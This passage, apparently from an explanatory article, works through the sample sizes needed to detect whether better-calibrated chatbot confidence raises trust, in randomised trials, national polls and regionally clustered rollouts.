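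Testing whether feedback changes the effect of calibration is harder, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own random error. If that change is also 0.13, each group needs about 1,860 people, or roughly 11,000 in total. A large provider could easily recruit that many users, but an academic laboratory probably could not.

If 30% of participants drop out, recruiting 8,000 people instead of 5,580 makes up for the smaller sample but not for the bias. People who lose trust are the most likely to stop using the chatbot, so average trust could rise among the remaining users of the worst version. Researchers should therefore keep surveying everyone they assigned, including those who have left.

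### Detecting the effect in a national poll

A successful trial would show an effect on users, which a national poll could still miss. Suppose trust in AI's answers rises from 50% to 53% of adults. Using the same 5% and 80%, the number of people needed in each wave of the survey is about

n = 0.5 × 7.85 / 0.03² ≈ 4,360

This applies to a simple random sample, but real polls weight their respondents to match the population, which makes the results less precise. Judging by their published margins of error, a poll like AP-NORC's would need nearly 8,000 people per wave and one like Pew's about 6,000. With its sample of about 1,000, AP-NORC can reliably detect only changes of about eight points or more.

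If better calibration affects only users' trust, the change will be smaller in the general population. About 49% of US adults use chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues, so if non-users don't change their minds, trust among users would have to rise by about six points to raise the national figure by three. Improving just one product would have an even smaller effect. If better calibration raised trust by six points only among the 24% of adults who use Gemini, the national figure would rise by about 1.4 points, and detecting that would require a simple random sample of about 19,000 people per wave.

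Large samples can reveal a small rise, but they can't identify its cause. To do that, a provider could introduce corrected confidence in a randomly chosen half of a country's regions while pollsters question users and non-users in all of them. People in the same region tend to have similar opinions, which further increases the required sample. With 200 interviews per region and a correlation of 0.01 between residents' answers, detecting a three-point difference would take about 13,000 people across about 65 regions in each half. Even then, national news coverage and conversations across regional borders would spread some of the effect to the comparison regions, so the measured difference would probably be smaller than the true effect.
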